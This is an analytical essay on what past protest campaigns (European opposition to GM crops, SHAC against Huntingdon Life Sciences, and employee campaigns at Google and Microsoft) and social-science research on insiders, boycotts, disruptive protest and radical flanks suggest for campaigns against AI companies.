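charlieh943 was more hesitant about disruptive protest, and gave allies inside the AI companies as a particular reason. He noted that many AI researchers were themselves protesting, whereas Greenpeace, farmers and others from outside biotechnology had led the crop campaign. He left open whether this difference was enough to justify a friendlier approach to AI companies. The crop campaign can't settle that question, because it had no allies at Monsanto to lose. It is evidence that a campaign can win a regional moratorium without insiders, but it provides little evidence about how much driving insiders away would harm a campaign that has them.

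Some readers objected that the crop protesters had been wrong. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops and that the scientific consensus was that they were safe. The dispute complicates Belfield's view that experts persuade best when they are united, since the public and the supermarkets decided the outcome without waiting for most experts to agree. It also suggests that, apart from helping a campaign win, knowledgeable insiders may make it less likely to win a mistaken demand.

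Harrison argued that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s was probably at least as strong as the AI lobby. That comparison is dated, because OpenAI was worth around $30 billion when he wrote and AI companies have grown enormously since. The two technologies also differ in how much a regional ban achieves. Austria could keep modified maize out of its fields whatever American farmers planted, and that was much of what its voters wanted. People who fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe gain less from a ban in one country. Harrison answered that the United States controlled enough of the supply of advanced chips to impose a temporary pause by itself.

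### The campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences

Undercover footage from inside Huntingdon Life Sciences in 1997 gave the company's opponents evidence of cruelty to animals. Covert filming can supply the kind of information an insider ally would, without campaigners winning over a real employee. In 1999 Greg Avery, Natasha Taylor and Heather Nicholson founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to shut the company down. Activists had recently closed several smaller businesses, including a kennel that bred beagles for laboratories and a farm that bred cats.

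Avery said the campaign had a hard core of about ten people, who attacked the company's finances because its laboratory was in the middle of nowhere, according to The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*. They pressured its shareholders, lenders, customers and suppliers, and later companies that did business with those companies. Ellefsen and Busher (2020), in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, count more than 250 firms that cut ties with Huntingdon. Their account draws on court records and interviews with 20 activists, a Huntingdon director and police officers.

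Much of the campaign was lawful, including about 850 demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites between 2000 and 2002. Clandestine groups also damaged property and made threats. The open and clandestine groups are hard to separate because SHAC's organisers researched and published targets that both could use, and some organisers took part in both open and clandestine action.

This worked on financiers because Huntingdon was a small part of their business. A former activist told Ellefsen and Busher that about ten protesters went to a London firm's champagne reception for investors, and one kicked over a table. He remembered reading witnesses' terrified accounts in the *Financial Times* the next day, and the firm then dropped Huntingdon. He thought the newspaper had exaggerated the danger, which suited the campaign. Faunalytics' *Learning From A Landmark Animal Rights Campaign*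 names HSBC and Merrill Lynch among the companies that dropped Huntingdon, and reports that the New York Stock Exchange delayed Huntingdon's listing by 15 months.

According to Animal Aid, a group that supported the campaign, the Royal Bank of Scotland threatened in January 2001 to call in Huntingdon's £22.5 million overdraft, and the company faced ruin until American backers stepped in. That July, Huntingdon was reportedly hours from bankruptcy when the British government changed the rules so that the Bank of England could rescue it, and the campaign never again came so close to bankrupting the company.

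Violence against individuals increased in 2001. In February attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home, and another manager was assaulted on his doorstep. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association counted 135 protest visits that year to the homes of people linked to the company. Over the following years activists burned employees' cars and spread false accusations about people to their neighbours. SHAC's spokeswoman condemned the attack on Cass. Nobody used lethal force, and Ellefsen and Busher think activists held back partly because many believed in non-violence and partly because they knew worse attacks would drive supporters away from the open campaign.

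The violence probably made a severe response easier to justify, but the order of events doesn't clearly show that it ruined a campaign that had been winning. Activists had already used threats and property damage during the successful years, and the first rescue came before the assault on Cass. The government also had a reason to step in whatever the activists did, because it saw the campaign as a threat to an important industry.

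Huntingdon and Stephens, its American backer, sued the activists, according to NAIA's *Huntingdon and backer Stephens sue activists*, which is sympathetic to animal research. Britain changed its law to let the company's investors hide their identities, and Parliament gave the police and prosecutors new powers. A 2005 act made it a specific offence to use unlawful acts or threats to make a firm stop doing business with an animal research organisation. In 2006, American courts jailed six members of SHAC's American branch. In May 2007, police in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands raided addresses linked to the campaign and made 32 arrests, according to SPLC's *British Arrest Animal Rights Activists*.

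In December 2008 a court found four activists guilty of blackmailing companies that supplied Huntingdon, Dolgin reported. SHAC's three founders went to prison in 2009, after a trial in which the court heard that damage and security had cost £12.6 million. Policing also backfired for a time. A former organiser told Ellefsen and Busher that clandestine attacks became more frequent and more serious as police cracked down on open protest.

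Some firms resumed dealing with Huntingdon as activists lost the ability to intimidate businesses, according to Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*. SHAC announced its end in September 2014. Huntingdon told The Independent that its research business had grown even in the worst years, though it had an interest in saying so. The campaign disrupted the company's finances and forced it to find new backers, but did not change its animal testing.

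### Ignoring employees and threatening them

Company size does not explain why the campaign against Monsanto did so much better than the one against Huntingdon. Monsanto was worth more than $25 billion and lost most of its European market for modified seed, while the much smaller Huntingdon survived. But Monsanto could survive losing Europe because it still sold to American farmers, whereas Huntingdon risked closing altogether. Size seems to have mattered more among the animal businesses. The kennel and the cat farm closed, and so did a guinea-pig farm whose owners gave in after activists stole a relative's remains from a grave in 2004. No government rescued these businesses as it had rescued Huntingdon.

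The availability of substitutes explains more. Supermarkets could buy different soya and banks could lend to someone else, so both gave way quickly. Drug companies could hire another laboratory, but they could not simply stop testing on animals, because regulators expected the results. If Huntingdon had closed, much of its work would probably have moved elsewhere. Ministers who wanted to keep the drug industry in Britain therefore had good reason to protect Huntingdon, whereas European governments could refuse modified crops without causing food shortages.

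Public sympathy also differed. The Sentience Institute found that people consistently support medical biotechnology more than modified food, and drug testing had a similar advantage, since patients could see what they might gain from it. A movement's tactics also affect how much sympathy it gets, and one activist told Ellefsen and Busher that "the big change came" on the day of the grave robbery. The two campaigns differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of Huntingdon's support came from its usefulness and how much from revulsion at the activists who opposed it.

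There is little direct evidence of how the threats affected Huntingdon's staff. The best comparison comes from Novartis, a Swiss drug company that activists attacked because of its links with Huntingdon. They desecrated a grave belonging to the family of its chief executive, Daniel Vasella, and burned down his holiday home. Pharm Exec, an industry magazine, claimed that morale improved when Vasella spoke out against the attackers. It also reported that 60 Novartis employees belonged to an internal animal-welfare group that met regularly to check that the company kept to its own standards. According to the magazine, Novartis scientists also discussed more humane testing with non-violent groups.

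So some employees cared about how the company treated animals, and outsiders who did not threaten them could talk to them about it. Those employees might have helped a campaign for fewer or gentler experiments. Like the electricians at Seabrook, they were unlikely to help a campaign to close their workplace, so SHAC's demand would have put most of them off even if its supporters had been polite. The threats made any contact riskier, because an employee who met activists might be helping the people who attacked her colleagues. The threats also let the company present itself as its employees' protector.

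Fear can silence employees without changing their views. Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* describes British researchers beginning to speak publicly about their work after the convictions had almost ended the violence. Opponents of genetically modified crops never frightened Monsanto's scientists into silence, and they didn't need to, because supermarkets and ministers could give them what they wanted.

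By the time SHAC closed, many of its former activists were trying to win over the public. One activist said, "we have to be nicer and quieter". They took up farming and veganism as causes, and some rescued animals without hiding their identities. Ellefsen and Busher attribute the change partly to fear of prison and partly to doubts about what the old methods had achieved.

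## What researchers have measured about insiders and confrontational tactics, 1995–2026

The former Huntingdon activists who decided to be "nicer and quieter" were judging from their own experience. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested similar judgements with surveys, company records and experiments. Some studied employees who press for change at work, and others how the public reacts to protest. Few studies cover both, so most of the research gives only indirect evidence about how a blockade outside an office affects the opinions of employees inside.

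### Employees who stay and press for change

Meyerson and Scully (1995) gave the name "tempered radicals" to employees committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may conflict with its dominant culture, in *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*. An environmentalist who likes her job at an oil company would be one. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a short paper from Simmons University, presents this approach as an alternative to leaving, surrendering or assimilating. A tempered radical may become an insider ally to outsiders campaigning for the same cause.

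A tempered radical can look a lot like one of Thomson's domesticated doubters, since both stay and choose their words carefully. The difference is whether the organisation changes what it does. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and personal reflections. That evidence is good for describing how tempered radicals work and the strain they are under, but it can't show how often they succeed.

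Research on these employees has since grown a great deal. *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges* (Heucher, Alt and colleagues, 2024) reviews it and calls them "insider social change agents". The review covered more than 400 articles and books, according to IMD's *No job title required*. *Driving change from within* (Alt, 2024) lists other names for them, including social intrapreneurs, reformers and activists. The review concerns changes whose purposes are distinct from the organisation's core strategies and operations. That would include an employee persuading an airline to serve less meat, but not one trying to make it stop flying. The review is therefore a better guide to reforming a company than to ending its main business.

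IMD also cites a survey of more than 8,600 employees by the polling firm GlobeScan and Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs. 82% believed they could help improve their company's social and environmental impact, but less than a quarter were doing work of this kind that was critical to the business. A campaign might hope to recruit employees who believe they could help but aren't yet doing such work, though saying this in a survey is easy, and the figures don't show whether outside pressure would make them more likely to act.

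### Health insurance for partners

Some of the clearest evidence that organised employees can change a company's policy concerns domestic-partner benefits, mainly health insurance for an employee's unmarried partner. In 1990 no major American corporation offered this insurance to the partners of lesbian and gay staff, but by early 2004 more than 200 of the Fortune 500, the country's largest companies by revenue, did. Raeburn (2004) found in *Working It Out* that most companies that adopted the benefits did so only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees pressed them. For a book on the same movement, Raeburn surveyed nearly 100 corporations, with and without such groups, and interviewed personnel executives and employee activists.

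Counting only the adopters that had faced pressure leaves out any companies that faced the same pressure and refused. *Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health Benefits by Corporations* addresses this with event history analysis, which estimates how quickly companies adopt a policy and accounts for those that have not yet done so. Among Fortune 500 companies, having a gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender employee group increased the rate of adoption. The effect was weaker where the resources of local advocacy organisations were highly concentrated. One possible explanation is that a dominant outside organisation was already doing some of the employee groups' advocacy.

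A company that treats its gay staff well is more likely both to let them form a group and to insure their partners, so the company's existing attitudes may explain benefits that are credited to the group. Companies were also competing for staff. CNN Money (2006) reported that 263 of the Fortune 500 offered partner benefits, up from 28 ten years earlier, and quoted the argument that a company could not risk turning away anyone in the talent pool. This explanation only partly conflicts with the employees' own account, since scarce staff have the bargaining power that Belfield described.

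Companies also copied one another. Briscoe and Safford (2008), who studied the spread of the same benefits, argued that adoption by companies known for resisting activists did the most to make the policy respectable. They called this the Nixon-in-China effect, after the anti-communist president whose visit to Beijing nobody could easily dismiss as weakness. If they are right, a campaign can gain more by persuading one resistant company than by persuading several that were expected to agree.

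### When companies concede to boycotts

Outsiders can win concessions too. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King studied newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. He proposed that a boycott threatens a company's tangible resources, such as sales, and its intangible ones, such as reputation, indirectly through the media. According to a summary of his results, companies were most likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation or sales had already suffered.

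This suggests that a boycott can work even if few customers stop buying, as long as executives fear the coverage. But newspapers do not report every boycott, so the study probably undercounts failures. A company in decline may also have changed course without a boycott. Conceding can mean anything from altering an advertisement to leaving a country, so the results do not show how likely a boycott is to stop a product.

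King (2011) explains that researchers expect protests and boycotts to work mainly by disrupting a target's resources and routines. This can work even if nobody at the target likes the protesters, as it did with the German drug companies, which slowed down without liking theirs. But a campaign that also wants allies needs some people to like it, and researchers have tested how disruption affects people's liking for a campaign.

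### What disruption does to public opinion

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on extreme protest, which they defined as protest seen as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The researchers registered their plans for three of them in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. People supported a movement less when its activists used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The result held for causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion.

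The later experiments also examined why support fell. According to the *Activist's Dilemma* abstract, participants thought the extreme protests immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the movement and identified with it less. A University of Toronto summary, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020), adds that support fell even among people who would naturally sympathise. An employee who half agrees with a campaign is more like those sympathisers than like a hostile bystander, though she also has a salary at stake.

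Some activists doubt that we can learn much about real protests from such experiments. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that the researchers made sure everyone in the study heard about a protest, whether moderate or extreme. In real life, far more people hear about soup thrown at a Van Gogh than about a march. He argues that a disruptive protest may win less support per viewer but more support overall because so many more people see it.

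That works only if each viewer becomes at least slightly more supportive. If the average viewer is put off, a larger audience makes things worse. Comparing extreme with moderate protest cannot settle this, because it does not show how people would have felt if they had read about no protest. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports an experiment with such a control group. Its 8,001 participants were a representative sample of French citizens. The protests described ranged from a peaceful march, to occupying an office building and blocking public transport, to damaging infrastructure. Compared with the control group, people who read about extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These drops were larger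 for more extreme protests.

This counts against Ozden's argument but doesn't entirely refute it, because a survey taken minutes after someone reads about a protest cannot measure how months of attention might affect politicians. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites work by Olzak and Soule (2009) linking environmental protests to more attention from legislators, though the fund pays for climate protests and so has an interest in finding that they work. Protests may also draw attention to the wrong subject. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from the University of Hamburg, advises protesters to consider whether people see their methods as legitimate, because otherwise the coverage is more likely to focus on the conflict than on the issue.

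Researchers also disagree about whether disruption damages the cause or just the group responsible. Nylund and colleagues described either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that the extreme tactics could alienate people from the activists, but that the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for climate action. The French sample was more than ten times as large, so it could detect a smaller drop. The most consistent result across these studies is that the activists lose support. Damage to their cause is less certain and probably smaller.

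### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A group that makes itself unpopular might still help more moderate groups in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this radical flank effect in two online experiments, with 1,116 and 1,656 American participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

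In the first experiment, some participants read about an animal rights group that held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that the group had blocked traffic and offices, thrown animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. On a seven-point scale, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 among people who read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among the others. In the second experiment, on climate groups, the averages were 73 and 69 out of 100. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, so people identified with it more.

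Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The group using radical tactics lost much more support. In the first experiment, its support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain. Whether the moderate group's gain is worth that loss depends on which group has to negotiate.

The researchers also varied the first group's demands. Some participants read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted to end the use of animals for food. The radical demand reduced support for the group about twice as much as the radical tactics did, but it had no consistent effect on support for the moderate group. A campaign to stop a technology makes a sweeping demand, and protesting politely does not make that demand popular. The construction unions' opposition at Seabrook had suggested the same.

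The benefit may be smaller in a real campaign than in the experiments. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and no company spokesman told them that the groups were really the same people. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the benefit could shrink or even become a loss if opponents got the public to link the two groups. The "radical tactics" also mixed confrontation with threats or violence. In the climate experiment, the activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, so the results cannot show the effect of a blockade alone.

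Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect around real protests that were disruptive but non-violent. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a wave of protests in 2022 by Just Stop Oil, which campaigns against fossil fuels. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to become supportive of Friends of the Earth. That fits a radical flank effect, but anyone who started following climate news that fortnight would have heard more about both groups. The survey had no comparison group of people the protests had not reached.

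The French experiment found no sign that extreme protest helped a more moderate climate group. It was larger than the two American experiments combined, though it used different protests in a different country. A radical group may sometimes help moderate groups slightly, but a campaign would be unwise to rely on this.

### Ten employees and a letter

Opinion surveys also miss part of how employees decide whether to act, because employees watch what their colleagues do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it, because being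 one of a few strikers is riskier when your job is insecure.

In an invented example of the model, ten employees are considering whether to sign an open letter criticising their company. Their thresholds run from 0 to 9, so one will sign before anyone else has, another will sign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. Each signature prompts the next until all ten have signed.

If the employee with a threshold of 1 instead wants to see two signatures first, the employee with a threshold of 0 signs, but nobody is willing to be second, and the letter stops at one name. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. An executive would take the first letter as a sign of company-wide revolt and the second as the work of one unhappy employee, although the two groups of employees are almost identical.

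Let *F*(*n*) be the number of employees whose threshold is *n* or lower. A letter with *n* signatures will next have *F*(*n*), and it stops growing when *F*(*n*) = *n*. *F*(1) is 2 in the original group, so the letter grows past one signature, but it is 1 in the altered group, so the letter stops there.

A confrontational tactic could create such a gap by making it riskier for employees to be seen to agree, as the Polaroid boycott did. Managers might treat anyone who signs a letter as a friend of the people who blocked the entrance that morning. A protest could also lower thresholds by persuading employees that the matter is urgent or that outsiders will defend them if the company retaliates. Campaigners cannot use the model to predict which of these will happen, but it does show that a small change in either direction may have a very large effect.

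The organisers could get around the gap by collecting signatures in secret and promising to publish them only if a minimum number of people sign, say three. Each signer then knows that at least two colleagues' names will appear with hers, which is enough for the person in the altered group with a threshold of 0 and the two with a threshold of 2. Once the organisers publish those three names, the employee with a threshold of 3 joins, and the rest follow.

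| Situation | Thresholds | Names published with no minimum | Names published with a minimum of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, … 9 | 10 | 10 |
| One person more nervous | 0, 2, 2, 3, … 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone more nervous by one | 1, 2, 3, 4, … 10 | 0 | 0 |

No minimum helps in the last case. Only two people would sign a letter with at least two other names on it, so it never reaches three, and every other minimum also leaves the letter one person short. Collecting signatures in secret can bring together people who are already willing to sign alongside others, but it can't make up for willingness that a tactic has destroyed across the whole group. It also depends on employees trusting the organisers to keep the list safe.

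Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, and this changes the result for large groups. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 whose members would join, on average, once 25 others had. When everyone followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part and the rest failed. When people deviated from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, all the groups eventually reached full participation, because someone always happened to join early and draw in others. The outcome for groups of ten remained unpredictable.

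One nervous person is therefore a bigger threat to a letter in a small team than in a company of thousands. But employees of a large company may see only what their own colleagues do, and then the company behaves more like many small groups. The simulated people could also drop out after joining, but a published signature is hard to take back, so real employees may be less inclined to sign on impulse.

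Granovetter's main warning was against inferring what individuals think from what their group does. Some AI company employees who did not sign the letter of July 2026 may have shared its concerns but stayed silent because too few of their own colleagues had signed early.

### From partner benefits to a company's main product

None of the protest experiments described here sampled employees of a company targeted by protesters. Simpson and colleagues described fictional activists throwing stones at employees' cars, but they asked members of the public to judge the activists, and employees might have judged them differently. Employees could react worse than the public because they already identify with their employer. But after a week of blockades, a manager may also find a staff petition more reasonable, much as participants did with the moderate groups. Testing these guesses would require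 surveying a target's employees before and after a protest and comparing them with staff at a similar company that had not been targeted.

Some of the findings about insiders probably carry over to a campaign against a product. Employees who want to stop a product face the same problem of who signs first as employees who want health insurance, but their thresholds are likely to be higher because they may lose their jobs if the campaign succeeds. Scarce skills should still give them bargaining power. King's results should also carry over in part, since a company under heavy media pressure has a reason to offer something, even if it is much less than the campaign wants.

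The success of the partner-benefits campaigns is much less likely to carry over to campaigns against AI developers. Other employees lost little when companies insured partners, but colleagues may organise against an employee who wants to halt the main product, as the four Polaroid employees who returned from South Africa in effect did.

Competition helped partner benefits spread. A company that offered them became more attractive to recruits, so its rivals had a reason to copy it, and each new adopter made the policy seem more normal. But a company that stops making its main product loses its customers to its rivals, which gives those rivals a reason to carry on. Employees at one company could win health insurance for their partners by themselves, but to halt a technology they would probably need allies at competing companies, or a government that could stop all the companies at once.

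## Employee campaigns at Google and Microsoft over military contracts, 2018–2025

Giving up a military contract is harder for a company than insuring its employees' partners, because it means turning away a paying customer. The company can still sell the same technology to everyone else. Employees have demanded that their company give up military contracts in four campaigns since 2018, three at Google and one at Microsoft, with very different results. Because three of the four were at the same company, they are easier to compare with one another than the campaigns against Monsanto and Huntingdon.

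### Project Maven

In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times' *Google workers urge C.E.O. to pull out of Pentagon A.I. project* reported more than 3,100 signatures in early April. The total later approached 4,000, nearly one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

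Management defended the contract at first. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* reports that Diane Greene, who led Google's cloud business, tried to reassure worried staff at a company-wide meeting. In May about a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, and academics outside Google published a letter supporting the staff. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse.

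Losing a dozen engineers would barely have slowed Google down, but the resignations came after thousands of signatures, and managers could not know how many more people would leave. Outsiders put much less pressure on the company, since there was no large boycott and the academics had nothing to withhold. Maven is therefore the best evidence among these cases that employees can change a company's decision largely by themselves.

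Giving up Maven also cost Google little. The project could eventually have brought in up to $250 million a year, according to Tech Brew's *Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military* (2022). That was about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue.

Employees had also asked for a lasting policy, and Google partly met that demand. It published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it remained open to working with governments and armed forces "in many other areas", according to The Nation's *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE*.

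Google removed the promise from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In 2026, Google DeepMind staff seeking union recognition asked for the promise to be restored, and for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026). Employees who win a voluntary policy have to be able to defend it later, when many of them may have left the company.

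### Dragonfly

The campaign against Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, could start only because someone leaked the project to journalists in August 2018. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, then resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values"; his case appears in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025). Employees also signed a public letter against Dragonfly after walkouts over Google's handling of sexual misconduct, according to Fortune's *At Amazon, Google and more, Big Tech employees are speaking out* (2019). The walkouts may have made the letter easier to organise, because people who had protested together knew which colleagues were willing to take a risk.

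Politicians and human rights groups, including Amnesty International, also campaigned against Dragonfly. In October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to stop developing it. Google confirmed in 2019 that it had ended the project.

Google halted Dragonfly, but it is harder to credit employees with that decision than with the company's withdrawal from Maven. The leak was necessary, since neither Amnesty nor Pence could have opposed a project they did not know about. After that, Google faced criticism from its staff, human rights groups and the American government at once. It also had no customers to lose, because it had not launched the product. Launching it would have required the Chinese government's permission, so the project might have failed anyway.

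### Project Nimbus and the sit-ins

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Tech Brew notes that Microsoft, IBM and Oracle reportedly wanted the contract as well. No Tech for Apartheid, a coalition of employees and outside groups, wanted Google and Amazon to drop it. The coalition's supporters protested publicly in September 2022, partly inspired by what Google employees had achieved in their campaign against Project Maven.

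In April 2024, after at least a year and a half of unsuccessful public protest, employees staged sit-ins at Google offices. Google fired 50 people over the protest, according to a headline in *The Guardian* that Abdalla cites. The contract remained in place, unchanged.

The sit-ins gave Google a justification for the dismissals that a petition would not have, much as the boycott had given Polaroid one. They also made it riskier for other employees to associate with the campaign. But the dismissals prompted at least one ally, Sofia Liguori in London, to get involved. Nobody seems to have measured how Google's other employees reacted, so it is unclear whether the campaign gained or lost support inside the company overall.

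Some activists do not regard dismissal as a failure. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer whom Abdalla quotes, argued that working for a complicit company made him complicit, even though he did not work on military technology. He advised employees to quit or get fired as loudly as possible, because organising "does not absolve you of complicity indefinitely". This is nearly the opposite of Thomson's "effectiveness" trap, in which an official keeps his job by keeping his objections mild. The advice makes sense for a person who mainly wants to stop contributing to a wrong, but it is worse for a campaign that needs insiders to recruit colleagues and report on management's plans, because the campaign loses an insider each time one follows it.

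Companies have also changed their contracts to make such campaigns harder. Abdalla writes that some contracts now include clauses that prevent cancellation because of worker pressure, and he cites reporting on Nimbus in discussing these changes. Such a clause leaves a manager who privately agrees with the protesters much less room to act, and the company may face a legal claim if it gives in.

### No Azure for Apartheid

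Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on Azure, its cloud-computing platform. He told In These Times, in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, that he had not known his work was helping the Israeli military in Gaza. He helped start No Azure for Apartheid, an employee campaign to end Microsoft's dealings with that military, and in October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus. Microsoft fired him soon afterwards.

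The campaign then became more disruptive. Employees interrupted speeches by Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had reviewed concerns raised by employees and the public, with help from an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence so far that Azure or Microsoft's AI had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. In July, 60 investors asked the company to examine how it checked for misuse, though their shares, worth $80 million, were only a tiny fraction of the company.

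On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, a practice the review had not found. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, one of the joint reports, drew on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance.

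Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August. Within days, current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters in Redmond and called on staff to strike. In late August protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). During these protests, a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest, The New Arab reported.

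On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s account and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. He thanked the newspaper and explained that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get, because it had promised not to look at customers' data.

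The encampment and the occupation of Smith's office probably did not start the review, since Microsoft announced it before either took place. They may still have influenced what the company did with the findings. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a *Guardian* report republished by the Irish Examiner, says the decision resulted directly from the investigation. *The Guardian* had an obvious interest in saying so, but Smith's message supports the claim. Smith also had an interest in thanking reporters and not protesters, because admitting that an occupation had worked would invite another.

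Insiders probably contributed in two ways. Protesting employees kept the subject in the news and helped to prompt the first review. Other insiders supplied information, which made them whistleblowers if they acted without Microsoft's consent. Reporters protected these sources' identities, so we can't tell whether the sources were involved with No Azure for Apartheid or even agreed with it. They provided evidence that a customer had broken Microsoft's terms of service, which already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Indrus Naidoo's delivery note had carried similar weight because of Polaroid's public promise of 1971.

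The outcome met only part of the campaign's demand that Microsoft end all its work for the Israeli military. It may have done little to reduce the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in 2026 after the inquiry, and No Azure for Apartheid attributed his departure partly to its own "relentless pressure", according to Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech to Spy*. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reported that in June the company promised new ways for employees to raise concerns anonymously and stricter checks before it signed national security contracts. A year after the encampment, organisers told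 KIRO 7 that the company still had to end its relationship with the Israeli military (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

### What employees at the two companies usually do

These four campaigns are famous, so they may give a misleading impression of employee activism. Abdalla tried to get a broader picture by searching ProQuest's U.S. Newsstream, an archive of American newspapers, for reports of actions by workers at Google and Microsoft up to 22 March 2025. The search returned 11,859 articles. He and a colleague selected 1,201 by title, read those, and found 154 relevant. These 154 articles described 153 actions by individuals or groups.

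| | Number of actions | Share of the 153 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Type of action** | | |
| Anonymous leaks and whistleblowing to the media | 33 | 22% |
| Petitions, forum discussions and other passive internal protest | 33 | 22% |
| Taking the employer to court | 25 | 16% |
| **Cause** | | |
| Pay, benefits and employment status | 43 | 28% |
| Diversity and discrimination | 24 | 16% |
| Palestine and opposition to war | 22 | 14% |
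| Sexual harassment | 15 | 10% |

Only about one in seven actions on Abdalla's list concerned war or Palestine. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla suggests that companies' harsher treatment of protesters may be one reason, but newspapers may also have covered protests less. When he compared his list with Collective Action in Tech, a separate database of group protests, only about 40% of the actions overlapped. His list omits the Microsoft protests of August 2025 and any petitions that newspapers did not report.

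Abdalla argues that employee campaigns now succeed less often than they did in 2018. That fits the cases here, but his counts can't confirm it because they record what employees did, not whether it worked.

He also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to judge 37 possible tactics. They saw four tactics at a time and picked the ones with the most and the least impact, then did the same for risk. A tactic's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as highest minus the share in which they picked it as lowest. If a rater sees a tactic in eight sets and picks it as having the most impact in four and the least in one, it scores 4/8 − 1/8, or 0.375.

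The raters mostly thought that riskier tactics had more impact. Among forms of protest, they rated strikes and disruption at work near the top for both risk and impact. They considered a public resignation much more effective than a quiet one and only slightly riskier. Violence, which Abdalla lists separately, scored highest on both measures. The ratings were consistent, but only five people completed a full set. The ratings are also activists' opinions, so their consistency doesn't show that the raters were right about what influences executives.

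Abdalla concludes that technology workers need a radical flank, though not necessarily a violent one, to make moderate employees look reasonable. Experiments by Simpson and colleagues partly support this, but in them the moderates gained only a little and the radicals lost more than that. Radical employees also risk dismissal, which would deprive the moderates of colleagues who might have helped them.

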